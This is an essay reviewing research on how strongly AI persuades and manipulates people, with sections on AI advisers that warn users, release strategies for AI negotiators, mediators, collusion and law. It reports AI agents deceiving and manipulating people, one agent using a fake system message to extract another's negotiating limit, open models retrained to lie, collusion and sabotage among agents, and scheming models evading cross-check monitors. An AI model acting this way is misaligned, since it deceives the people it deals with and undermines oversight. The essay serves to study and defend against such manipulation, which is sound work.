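The Magentic Marketplace tests showed that some delegates are much harder to manipulate than others. A company can replace an easily manipulated delegate with a better one, but it can't replace the person the delegate represents, so how strongly AI persuades people matters even if everyone has a good delegate.

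### How strongly AI persuades people

The largest study is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*. In it, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a language model that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, agreement moved by 9.4 points in the average test condition, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

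The researchers also measured what made the models more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data about the participant | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to make facts up, compared with telling it to use facts | No significant change |

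Personal data, such as people's age, politics and reasons for their opinions, added very little. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that other studies of personalisation have produced conflicting results. A company's customer records may therefore be more useful for estimating what someone will pay than for tailoring an argument to them.

Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, but making more claims tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods seem more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds. An adviser that caught every false statement might therefore leave much of the persuasion intact.

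A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models with elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It wrote about 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. People also barely noticed falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt lied to.

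Changing a survey answer has no consequences for the respondent, so these figures may overstate the effect when something is at stake. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chatbots campaigning for Trump or Harris in 2024 moved the other side's voters by only about two to four points, and seldom changed how anyone planned to vote. But the 2026 study also let people donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, and talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

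Shopping is closer to bargaining. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people each choose a book to receive. Among people who used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22% chose one, about what chance would produce. Among those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61% did. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so choosing one wasn't necessarily a mistake. People who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were also about as likely as others to keep their book rather than swap it for a dollar.

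The chatbot in this experiment played a helpful shopping assistant. A person's own AI can therefore manipulate them if the company that runs it earns money from sellers.

### Two AIs on opposite sides

If each side has a persuasive AI, their effects on a listener might cancel out. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues come close to testing this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). In their first experiment, 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The sizes of the two effects were statistically indistinguishable, so the truth gave neither side much of an advantage on average.

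People who had heard the case for the theory then talked to a second AI, which rebutted the first AI's false claims and told them they had been misled. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation.

This is encouraging for the levelling position, but the second AI had the advantages of replying last, having access to what the first AI had said, and being right. A landlord's AI could reply again after the tenant's adviser had finished, and an adviser with only the tenant's account of a phone call couldn't identify which claims to rebut.

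A person's own AI might even do harm if it is easily persuaded. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), a Japanese experiment with 480 people, a second AI objected to a persuader's arguments, and people tended to go along with the persuader once that AI gave in. A tenant whose AI adviser objects and then concedes may be more convinced than a tenant with no adviser.

### An AI that warns its user

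An adviser can warn its user about what the other side is doing instead of arguing the opposite case. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people, who made decisions such as which fund to invest in or which candidate to hire while chatting with an AI that sometimes had a hidden goal. When it had one, the AI achieved that goal 65.4% of the time. The figure fell to 30.4% when a second AI read the conversation and sent the participant private warnings.

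In simulations with AI systems in the user's role, the manipulator succeeded in 34.7% of cases without an adviser, 13.5% with an adviser weaker than the manipulator, and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. The weaker adviser therefore gave almost nine-tenths of the protection of the stronger one. If this holds outside simulations, the capability gap matters much less for spotting manipulation than for haggling over a price, and a free adviser could be nearly as good as an expensive one.

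The warnings also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision when the first AI was honest, partly because the adviser mistook ordinary discussion of pros and cons for steering. The adviser prevents 35 bad decisions per 100 manipulative conversations and spoils 8.6 good ones per 100 honest conversations. If both kinds of error are equally bad, it does more good than harm only if more than about 20% of conversations are manipulative. If falling for manipulation is five times as bad as missing good advice, the threshold drops to about 5%. An adviser that interrupts every chat could easily do more harm than good, but one that switches on when a stranger asks for money probably wouldn't.

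*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger benefit. Its 488 participants asked for advice from an AI that was secretly pushing a harmful idea, such as taking big financial risks. Belief in the idea rose by 15.3 points without warnings, but by only 3.3 points when warning labels on the AI's messages named its tactics.

However, the labels came from the manipulator's own plan, which a real adviser would never see. When another AI had to identify the tactics from the text alone, it hardly agreed with human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. Wachowiak and colleagues' adviser had no access to the manipulator's plans and still helped. Perhaps an adviser doesn't need to name the tactic correctly, as long as it gets the user to stop and check who benefits.

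Simpler warnings have had mixed results:

- *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that telling people that AI models may have motives to persuade or manipulate cut political persuasion by about half.
- In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory had no detectable effect on how well it did so.
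- In the e-book experiment, "Sponsored" labels and a warning at the start lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 61% to 55%, which could be chance.

The second result is good news, because that AI relied on evidence, which people should listen to. The third is more worrying for bargaining, because people may discount a political argument when they suspect a motive behind it, yet still follow a recommendation that seems to suit them.

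People can also trust an adviser without acting on its advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people considered AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but gave about the same amount to charity whether they talked to an AI, a person or nobody.

### When the manipulator expects the adviser

The manipulators in these experiments weren't trained to get around an adviser, but real manipulators will plan for advisers if everyone has one. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models someone who wants to steer a decision and can predict what the other person's AI will recommend, perhaps by asking the same AI.

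Suppose a customer thinks a used car is worth $10,000, and the customer's AI agrees. A salesperson wants the customer to believe it is worth $12,000. In the model, people average the opinions they hear with their own, and this customer gives every opinion equal weight. If the customer has no AI, the salesperson has to claim that the car is worth $14,000, because the average of $10,000 and $14,000 is $12,000. If the customer also consults an AI, the salesperson has to claim $16,000. The table applies Liu and Sinchaisri's formula to this example.

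| Customers who consult an AI | Salesperson's best claim | What customers without an AI believe | What customers with an AI believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $14,000 | $12,000 | – |
| Half | $14,615 | $12,308 | $11,538 |
| All | $16,000 | – | $12,000 |

When all buyers consult the same predictable AI, it protects none of them, because the car salesperson exaggerates just enough to cancel its advice. When only half consult it, it protects them a little, but the other half believe the car is worth $308 more than they would if nobody had an AI. This happens because the salesperson can't tell the two groups apart and exaggerates to both.

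The model assumes that people never become suspicious, however extreme the claim. A customer whose AI estimates $10,000 should stop trusting a salesperson who claims $16,000. But in a forecasting experiment with 69 people, Liu and Sinchaisri found that participants gave weight to both sources of advice and to their own first guess. They also had one adviser deliberately lean the other way to correct the AI's errors, which made participants' final forecasts more accurate on average. Offsetting an AI's advice can therefore work at least partly on real people, and a dishonest adviser could use the same method. When consulting the AI took an extra step, some participants never tried to consult it, and others tried and failed.

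A personal AI would do better to tell its user to disregard any valuation the salesperson can't support than to just offer a second number for the user to average with the salesperson's.

### What debate experiments add

AI safety researchers have studied a similar problem since 2018, when Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a less capable judge. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. By 2024, experiments had shown that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer alone, according to a summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

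Newer experiments have found more favourable results for human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% among judges with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% among sceptics.

In five experiments, Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI that argued for one answer, right or wrong, left accuracy at about 50%. This supports the idea that a second advocate is useful even when the first is very persuasive. But the people who read debates happened to start below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, and ended not far above it, so matched advocates seem to make a judge somewhat more accurate but still unreliable.

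AI judges did worse. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read the debates, but the small open model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. A delegate running on a small model could therefore start with the right view of a dispute and abandon it after reading both sides' arguments. It might do better to follow fixed rules about what to accept than to weigh the other side's arguments.

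In a private sale, the buyer is both a party and the judge, and one of the debaters can stop talking. The debates also had equal turns and a word limit, which removed the advantage of saying more that made AI so persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' later study.

### Whether detection is easier than attack

AI persuades people best in long conversations, which a person can avoid by having their own AI read the messages. A tenant's AI, for example, can pass on only the price, the dates and any documents from a landlord's AI. Limiting the other side's AI to human speed and message length made it 4.2 points less persuasive, so even an AI that only summarized the messages might help, provided that the summary left out most of the claims rather than repeating them in fewer words.

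Waiting before deciding also helps, because persuasion fades. In the 2025 study, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. But a signed lease is still binding after the persuasion fades, so a delay protects people only if it comes before they commit.

Demanding proof is probably the most useful defence, and people rarely use it. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, only 1.1% of messages to the AI from people who received warnings asked for sources or evidence. An AI delegate can ask every time without feeling rude or getting tired. Missing proof is also a reason for suspicion, as in Milgrom and Roberts' analysis.

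Selective truth is much harder to deal with. A seller might say that three people viewed the car this week without mentioning that all three turned it down. The statement is true, and proof of the viewings would only make it more convincing. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how language models mislead with facts, draws on earlier research showing that people use true statements strategically this way.

Costello and colleagues' results suggest that AI is good at misleading people with largely accurate claims. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information reduced how much it raised belief in conspiracy theories from 11.9 points to 4.6, and hardly changed how much it lowered belief when debunking them. But even in the quarter of conversations whose claims were most accurate, arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. A fact-checker would object to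 little in many of those conversations.

An AI adviser may be able to protect people from misleading omissions more easily in bargaining than in politics, because the facts that the other side would benefit from leaving out are fairly predictable. If a seller mentions that a property has had three viewings, the adviser can ask whether anyone made an offer. It can advise against paying more until the seller answers, without having to prove that the seller is misleading anyone.

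*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) found in a trial with 233 people that an AI given only a hidden goal steered decisions about as well as one that also used established psychological tactics. So anyone who can write a one-line instruction can probably manipulate people this way. An AI defending its user also has to get them to heed its warnings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested an animated dog that alerts people to manipulative messages, and 80% of the 150 participants didn't flag a single such message themselves. The study treats recognising manipulation and resisting it as separate outcomes, and people may do one without the other.

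On balance, resisting manipulation seems easier than manipulating when a person's AI negotiates for them and can insist on documents, stick to its limits and leave the negotiation. Resisting seems harder when the person talks to the other side's AI directly, especially if the important claims are true but incomplete.

### What these experiments leave out

None of these experiments had a person bargain for real money, with help from their own AI, against a manipulative AI that expected them to have that help. Wachowiak and colleagues' study comes closest, but its manipulators couldn't see the adviser's warnings and had no practice at getting around them. No study followed people for months to see whether they still read the warnings after a series of false alarms.

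There is even less evidence about people without AI. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026) uses a simulated market to study how sellers adapt to assistants and what happens to buyers who have none. To test this with people, researchers could give advisers to none, half or all of the buyers in a market, let the sellers' AIs adapt for several weeks, and compare what the buyers without advisers pay.

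## What follows for releasing negotiation models

Developers have to decide how to release AI negotiators before anyone has run such experiments. AI researchers faced a similar choice in 2019, when OpenAI initially held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a language model that could mass-produce plausible fake reviews and news. Some critics of that decision borrowed an argument from computer security, where publishing a flaw tends to help the people who fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) concluded in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that this argument often doesn't work for AI.

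### Whom a release helps

Shevlane and Dafoe judge a release by whether it helps attackers more than defenders. They consider what attackers could do without the release and whether attackers are able to use it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the published work but not to produce it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe also consider whether an effective defence exists and can reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost.

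Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the maker can usually write a fix within weeks and deliver it through automatic updates. Flaws in locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock systems by hand. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the lock problem because it exploits ordinary social habits. When criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, they relied on people's trust in familiar voices, which no update can remove.

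If a manipulator finds a message that tricks AI delegates into revealing their negotiating limits, the supplier can fix all its delegates at once, but there is no equivalent fix for a message that frightens human tenants. Releasing a negotiation model is therefore more likely to favour defenders where AIs bargain with each other than where an AI bargains with a person.

The balance also depends on how many new manipulators a release equips. In the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, an AI adviser cut a manipulative AI's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%. If a release gave everyone that adviser, and each manipulator made as many attempts as before, the number of equipped manipulators would have to slightly more than double for total successes to rise. If only half of people used the adviser, an increase of more than 37% would be enough. A release that mostly reaches companies with negotiators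 of their own would stay well below these thresholds, but one that equips thousands of small-time fraudsters for the first time might exceed them.

Shevlane and Dafoe consider only deliberate misuse and leave out a technology's other benefits. Those benefits are the main reason to release AI negotiators. Such a tool could lead to somewhat more manipulation and still leave most people better off because they would make more and better deals.

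### Five ways to release a negotiator

The options differ mainly in how much control the developer keeps and who gets the tool first.

| Option | Who gains most | What a determined manipulator does | What has to be true for it to work well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone who can run a model but not train one | Retrains it to serve only one side | Defences work even if manipulators can study them |
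| Hosted access with rules | Ordinary users without technical skills | Lies to the agent or switches to an open model | Hosted models bargain clearly better than open ones |
| Early release to weaker parties | Tenants, small suppliers and others about to sign long contracts | Poses as an eligible user | Early terms last, and weaker parties adopt the tool quickly |
| Mediator only | Parties with several issues to trade | Lies to the mediator | Better trades can add a lot of value, and both sides trust the mediator |
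| Withholding | Companies that can build or buy their own | Uses a general model or builds a negotiator | Few people can get a good negotiator any other way |

### Why a cooperative goal doesn't survive open release

The weights of a model are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who downloads them can change them. Suppose a developer trains a negotiator to maximise the product of both sides' gains. The model bargains thousands of times, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights, θ, in the direction that raises the expected score, R:

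θ ← θ + η ∇E[R],

where η is the size of the step. The result is a negotiator that proposes 60 in the sale between 40 and 80.

Whoever runs the training supplies R, so a person who downloads the model can continue the same process with the seller's gain as the score. The offers will then drift from 60 towards 70, and if the score doesn't penalise lying, the model may also learn to invent a rival buyer. It won't have to relearn how to read a buyer's messages or predict a reply, because those skills serve both goals. The manipulator therefore pays only for the last step of training, which costs less than the training the developer has already paid for. Miceli-Barone and colleagues retrained a small open model in much this way, and it became greedier and less honest.

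Leaving the dangerous knowledge out of a model, rather than adding a good goal, would also make the model worse at protecting buyers. It can't warn a buyer about a false deadline very well if it can't predict how the buyer will react to one.

Open release also gives honest users control they can't easily get elsewhere. A consumer group can adapt the model for its members, and no supplier can later raise the price or pass members' data to sellers. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that published insights mostly help experts, code helps people with less skill, and weights help those who can't afford to train a model. A developer could therefore release the parts that favour defence, such as the program that blocks offers beyond the user's limit, while keeping a highly persuasive model private.

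Rules that demand proof are much safer to release than tools that detect manipulation. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" introduced Grover, an AI that wrote fake news for research, and found that articles Grover's own detector had let through were harder to catch afterwards. A manipulator with a copy of an adviser can likewise test messages on it before sending them. If the adviser catches 90% of manipulative messages, the manipulator needs to draft only about ten to find one that gets past it. With a rule that demands proof, a landlord who knows that the tenant's delegate will ask for the inspection report still has to produce it.

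### Rules on a hosted service

A hosted negotiator runs on its supplier's computers, so the supplier can refuse requests, keep records, ban accounts and fix weaknesses for everyone. These controls work well against tricks visible in a transcript, such as the fake system message that one agent in the chair negotiation used to learn the other's limit.

A strict rule against lying works badly against users' lies about the outside world. If a seller falsely tells their own agent that someone else has offered 75, the agent will pass on the claim in good faith, and the model's supplier can't tell whether the other buyer exists. The supplier could require evidence for such claims, but honest sellers would then have to document every outside offer, even those made by phone.

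A manipulator can also switch to an open model that has no rules. In the sale, an honest offer brought the seller an expected 24 and a lie brought 28, so switching in order to lie is profitable only if the open model would earn more than six-sevenths of what the hosted model would earn from the same lie. A supplier would have to measure this gap directly, because it can't be inferred from how far open models lag in general. A large gap would make the supplier's rules more effective, but it would also further disadvantage people who can't afford the hosted model.

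### A head start for weaker parties

Security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public. A developer could similarly give an AI negotiator to tenants' groups, legal aid clinics and small suppliers some months before landlords and large buyers get it. This would help most with long contracts, because terms agreed during the head start can remain in force after it ends.

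Large companies have had AI negotiators for years, so an early release would often help weaker parties catch up rather than get ahead. A few months may not be long enough for them to catch up, since many employers in New Jersey's wage disputes were still going without lawyers after more than a decade. The developer would need to help people use the tool, for example through the clinics that tenants already visit.

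A landlord could get early access by borrowing a tenant's account, so limiting what the tool does would be more reliable than checking who uses it. A version that only prepares a tenant's side of an eviction case can't bargain for the landlord, although the landlord could still practice against it.

### Releasing only a mediator

A developer could also offer a negotiator only as a mediator that both parties must agree to use. That makes one-sided use harder, but either party could still lie to the mediator.

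Suppose the mediator asks each side for its limit in confidence and sets the price halfway between the two limits. The seller would accept as little as 40. Buyers' limits are spread evenly from 40 to 100, and every buyer answers truthfully. The averages below count failed talks as zero.

| Limit that the seller reports | Chance of a deal | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
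| 40 (the truth) | 100% | 15 | 15 |
| 60 | 67% | 20 | 6.7 |

The seller earns more by reporting 60 than by reporting any other figure. Buyers lose more than half of their gain, and a third of the deals that would have benefited both sides don't happen.

Better design can reduce this problem but not remove it. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* acknowledges that a mediator can't always make honesty the best strategy without giving up many good deals, because of impossibility theorems in economics. Forethought hopes instead for mediators where lying rarely helps, helps only a little, or helps only in situations that are hard to recognise.

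Ordinary bargaining has the same problem, since a seller can exaggerate to a buyer as easily as to a mediator. A mediator is therefore most useful where good trades can add a lot of value, as with a job offer that covers salary, holidays and a start date. It also has to stay on the supplier's computers, because anyone with its weights could turn it into a delegate by changing its instructions.

### Who keeps the tools when a developer withholds them

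Withholding an AI negotiator mostly affects people who can't get one any other way. A retailer that already uses AI to bargain with suppliers will keep doing so, and the developer still has its own model. A small fraudster loses a tool, but so does a consumer group that would have used it against the fraudster and the retailer.

Forethought thinks negotiation tools are so useful that someone will almost inevitably build them. It argues that if careful developers stay out, the tools will still arrive, but with less thought about the risks and less widespread access. Shevlane and Dafoe reject a version of this argument. They think researchers should consider what decision they would want the whole field to make, and disregard the excuse that another group will soon publish the same work.

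Forethought has the better case on ordinary haggling assistants. General-purpose models can already haggle, and a person can ask one to bargain ruthlessly in one sentence, so withholding specialised assistants would protect few people even if the whole field did it. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule makes more sense for tools that take unusual data or expensive training to build, such as a network that predicts people's choices from their past behaviour, like the one Dezfouli and colleagues trained their agents against. If every developer kept such tools private, small-time manipulators would struggle to replace them, but large companies with millions of customer records could still build their own.

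### Designs meant to favour defence

Forethought wants developers to choose carefully among designs instead of speeding up every tool that helps people coordinate. Three of the six technologies it sketches would directly limit what a manipulator can do.

In one design for automated negotiation, each person tells an AI delegate openly what they want. The delegates talk through a neutral mediator, and each returns to the person it represents with a proposal and an explanation of why more would be hard to get. If the mediator passes on only terms and evidence, the other side's AI can't send that person the long, fast stream of claims that made AI so persuasive in experiments.

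The arbitration design would let parties write into their contract that an AI will settle disputes. The arbitrator would gather records, interview both sides and explain its decision. Either side could pay a small fee for another review, pay more for a human auditor, and ultimately go to court. Milgrom and Roberts' result, in which opposed parties expose each other's omissions, depends on someone judging the evidence, and hiring a person to do that is too expensive for most private deals.

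Forethought also suggests that the arbitrator add a small sanction when it finds evidence that is very likely fraudulent, but a small sanction may not deter much. A lie that gains the seller an extra 4 is still profitable unless the sanction multiplied by the chance of discovery exceeds 4. The sanction must therefore be more than 8 if the arbitrator discovers half of such lies, and more than 40, the whole surplus in the sale, if it discovers a tenth.

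Confidential monitoring could make deception more likely to be discovered. An AI auditor would read one party's private records, answer only the questions both parties agreed on, and delete the data. For example, a buyer could confirm that a rival offer exists without learning who made it.

AI negotiators aren't ready for high-stakes use. Forethought says that the necessary security doesn't exist yet, and that nobody has worked out how to make a delegate serve its principal's real interests instead of flattering the principal. It recommends starting with small matters, such as the temperature of an office.

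### Collusion and coups

Confidential channels can also help people plan harm. Forethought warns that AI companies could use them to collude against the rest of society, and that a small group could use them to plot a coup. It also worries that people may become more selfish or criminal if automated deals replace the social ties that now reward good behaviour.

Plotters have to find each other, agree on who gets what, and make sure nobody backs out. Tools for matching people, bargaining and verifying promises in secret would help them do all three. Universal access doesn't automatically cancel the danger, because the victims of a plot aren't part of the negotiation and may not know it exists. Forethought hopes that the rest of society could use the same tools to organise against such plots, but a large public usually takes longer to organise than a few conspirators.

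Monitoring could expose some collusion, but it would reduce privacy. If too many people can see what users want, companies and governments can exploit those users, but if nobody can see it, criminals can hide. Forethought suggests a filter that controls who sees which data, though it admits that it doesn't know the best approach. The filter would have to cover agents as well as their owners. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion, sabotage and failures to coordinate in experiments with groups of Claude agents.

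Another objection is that if the same few models act as delegates, mediators, arbitrators and auditors, anyone who subverts them could influence a huge number of deals at once. The models could also pursue aims of their own.

Defenders of the designs reply that much of this work doesn't need the strongest models, and that effective scheming would require considerably more capable systems than today's. Developers could use older, weaker models, or run them alongside newer ones and investigate any disagreements. The defenders consider outside manipulation of the AI layer a more urgent problem than scheming.

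The cross-check is useful only if the models fail in different ways. If two models each miss a planted instruction 10% of the time, both will miss it 1% of the time when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% of the time when they come from the same family and make the same mistakes. A scheming model might also find it easy to influence an older, less capable one. The reply is therefore more convincing for a system that combines models from several companies than for one built on a single company's models.

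### A baseline service worth having

Forethought thinks that tools that use a lot of computing power, including those for negotiation and arbitration, might mostly help wealthy actors by default. A government or charity could guarantee everyone a basic negotiator, as Krier proposes, but spending public money on some features would help more than spending it on others.

Protecting users from manipulation probably gives the most benefit for the money. In simulations, a weak adviser gave most of the protection of a strong one, and a simple automatic check can enforce the user's limit. Equalising haggling ability costs more, because a better model on the other side will still tend to win a larger share. A baseline service could therefore prevent the worst deals without guaranteeing an even match.

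Giving everyone the same adviser would be a mistake, because a salesperson who can predict its advice can exaggerate to offset it, as in Liu and Sinchaisri's model. Several publicly funded advisers built on different AI models would be harder to predict and less likely to fail in the same way.

### Telling people how good their agent is

People can't choose a better agent if they don't know that theirs is weak. Anthropic reports that in Project Deal, people with the smaller model didn't notice their disadvantage. Buyers using Claude Haiku 4.5 paid sellers using Claude Opus 4.5 an average of $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides used Opus. The two groups of deals involved different goods, so the model may not account for the whole difference.

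Besides a general ranking, a useful label would show buyers how well an agent negotiates as a buyer, how often it accepts a bad deal and how well it resists planted instructions. Suppliers would have to repeat the tests after each update.

Users would learn much less from a setting marked "tough" or "friendly". In Anthropic's book market, researchers told half of the agents to be ruthless and told the other half to also help everyone get a book they liked. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus made about six times as much difference.

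Realtid also reports that the researchers compared AI agents with human representatives. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether an agent has understood its client. That test matters because the agents in the book market were only slightly better than chance at predicting their owners' preferences.

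Suppliers should give these results to the agent's user but not to the other side during a negotiation. A seller who could see that a buyer's agent had a low score would know to target that buyer.

### When one supplier serves both sides

A few companies supply most of the leading models, so the same company will often serve both the buyer and the seller. If four companies had 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market and buyers and sellers were paired at random, both sides would use the same company's model in 30% of deals.

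Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect firms to compete to design, deploy and monetise agents. That competition gives suppliers a reason to make good agents, but also to favour clients who pay more. A supplier could give a retailer a better model than it gives the retailer's customers, or let the retailer's agent learn from what customers have told their own agents. It could also accept payment for recommending certain products, as the persuasive chatbot in the e-book experiment in effect did.

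Lawyers deal with such conflicts partly by refusing clients. American professional rules generally prevent a lawyer from representing both sides of the same lawsuit. This would be impractical for an AI supplier, which would have to turn away nearly a third of deals in the example above. A duty of loyalty could instead forbid the supplier from sharing one client's information with another client's agent, or from taking money from the other side. It could also require the supplier to tell users when the other side has a better version.

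Regulators could test for favouritism without reading anyone's private conversations. They could run invented negotiations through the service, swap which side has the expensive account, and compare the results. If both accounts are supposed to use the same model, the swap shouldn't change how much each side gets.

### Whether companies can refuse to deal with agents

A free, loyal and capable agent can't help its user with a company that blocks it. The most important court case so far concerns Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that it wouldn't allow Perplexity's AI products to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

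Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon. The court found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, even if customers had given theirs (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

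The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on August 4, 2026. According to its opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating Amazon's site. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not access them. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the ruling the first by a federal appeals court on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to AI agents.

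The appeals court's ruling makes it harder for a company to use anti-hacking law against its customers' agents, but it doesn't give customers a right to use agents. The court decided only whether a temporary ban should stand, and sent the case back for further proceedings. A company might still close accounts that break its terms or redesign its website to confuse agents. The court's reasoning also might not cover an agent that logs in from its supplier's computers without using the customer's browser.

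A legal right to use an agent would have to take companies' real problems into account. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports Amazon's argument that AI traffic forces it to filter out false ad views before it charges advertisers. A fair rule might require agents to identify themselves, and allow companies to block abusive agents but not those that merely compare prices or haggle. The identification should show that the visitor is an agent and who is responsible for it, but not which model it runs on, for the same reason that sellers shouldn't see the model's test scores.

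### What an honest representative may do

An agent also needs rules for how hard it may push for its user. In October 2026, the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about this. Anthropic declined to comment, so the details come from people familiar with its thinking. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the story, *Can AI Get You A Better Deal*, the company wants to learn how lawyers represent clients while respecting fair outcomes. It is also considering how often agents should consult their users, and how agents can judge each other's reliability without becoming increasingly suspicious.

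The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but under its commentary, statements about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily don't count as such facts. By that standard, a seller's agent could say that it won't go below 70 when it would accept 40, but it couldn't claim to have another buyer when it didn't. An AI agent could follow the same rule, though the rule would still let the more skilled bluffer get the better deal.

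Anthropic has also considered a digitally signed document that confirms the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow, which Realtid compares to a power of attorney. An agent could then refuse to deal with other agents whose rules permit lying. The document would have to leave out the user's reservation price, and it would prove only what the user told the agent to do. A seller who had removed an open model's safeguards against lying could still sign a promise of honesty. The signature would help mainly by giving the buyer someone to hold responsible afterwards.

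### What the law forbids

The law already covers some manipulation by AI. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It also prohibits systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

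An AI that frightens a poor tenant into giving up a home could meet that condition, but one that gets an extra $15 for a used chair almost certainly wouldn't. Consumer law covers many smaller cases. The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices and the US ban on deceptive practices apply to businesses whether a person or a program makes the claim. A private seller is mostly subject to ordinary fraud law, and few buyers would go to court over $15.

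These laws weren't written for deals between agents. The AI Act's ban concerns distorting people's behaviour, so it is unclear whether it covers a message that tricks a buyer's AI into revealing the buyer's limit. It is also unclear who is responsible when an agent lies without its user's knowledge. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". Requiring agents to keep a transcript that either party can show to a court would be a modest start, since a buyer who never saw the conversation can't otherwise prove what the seller's agent claimed.
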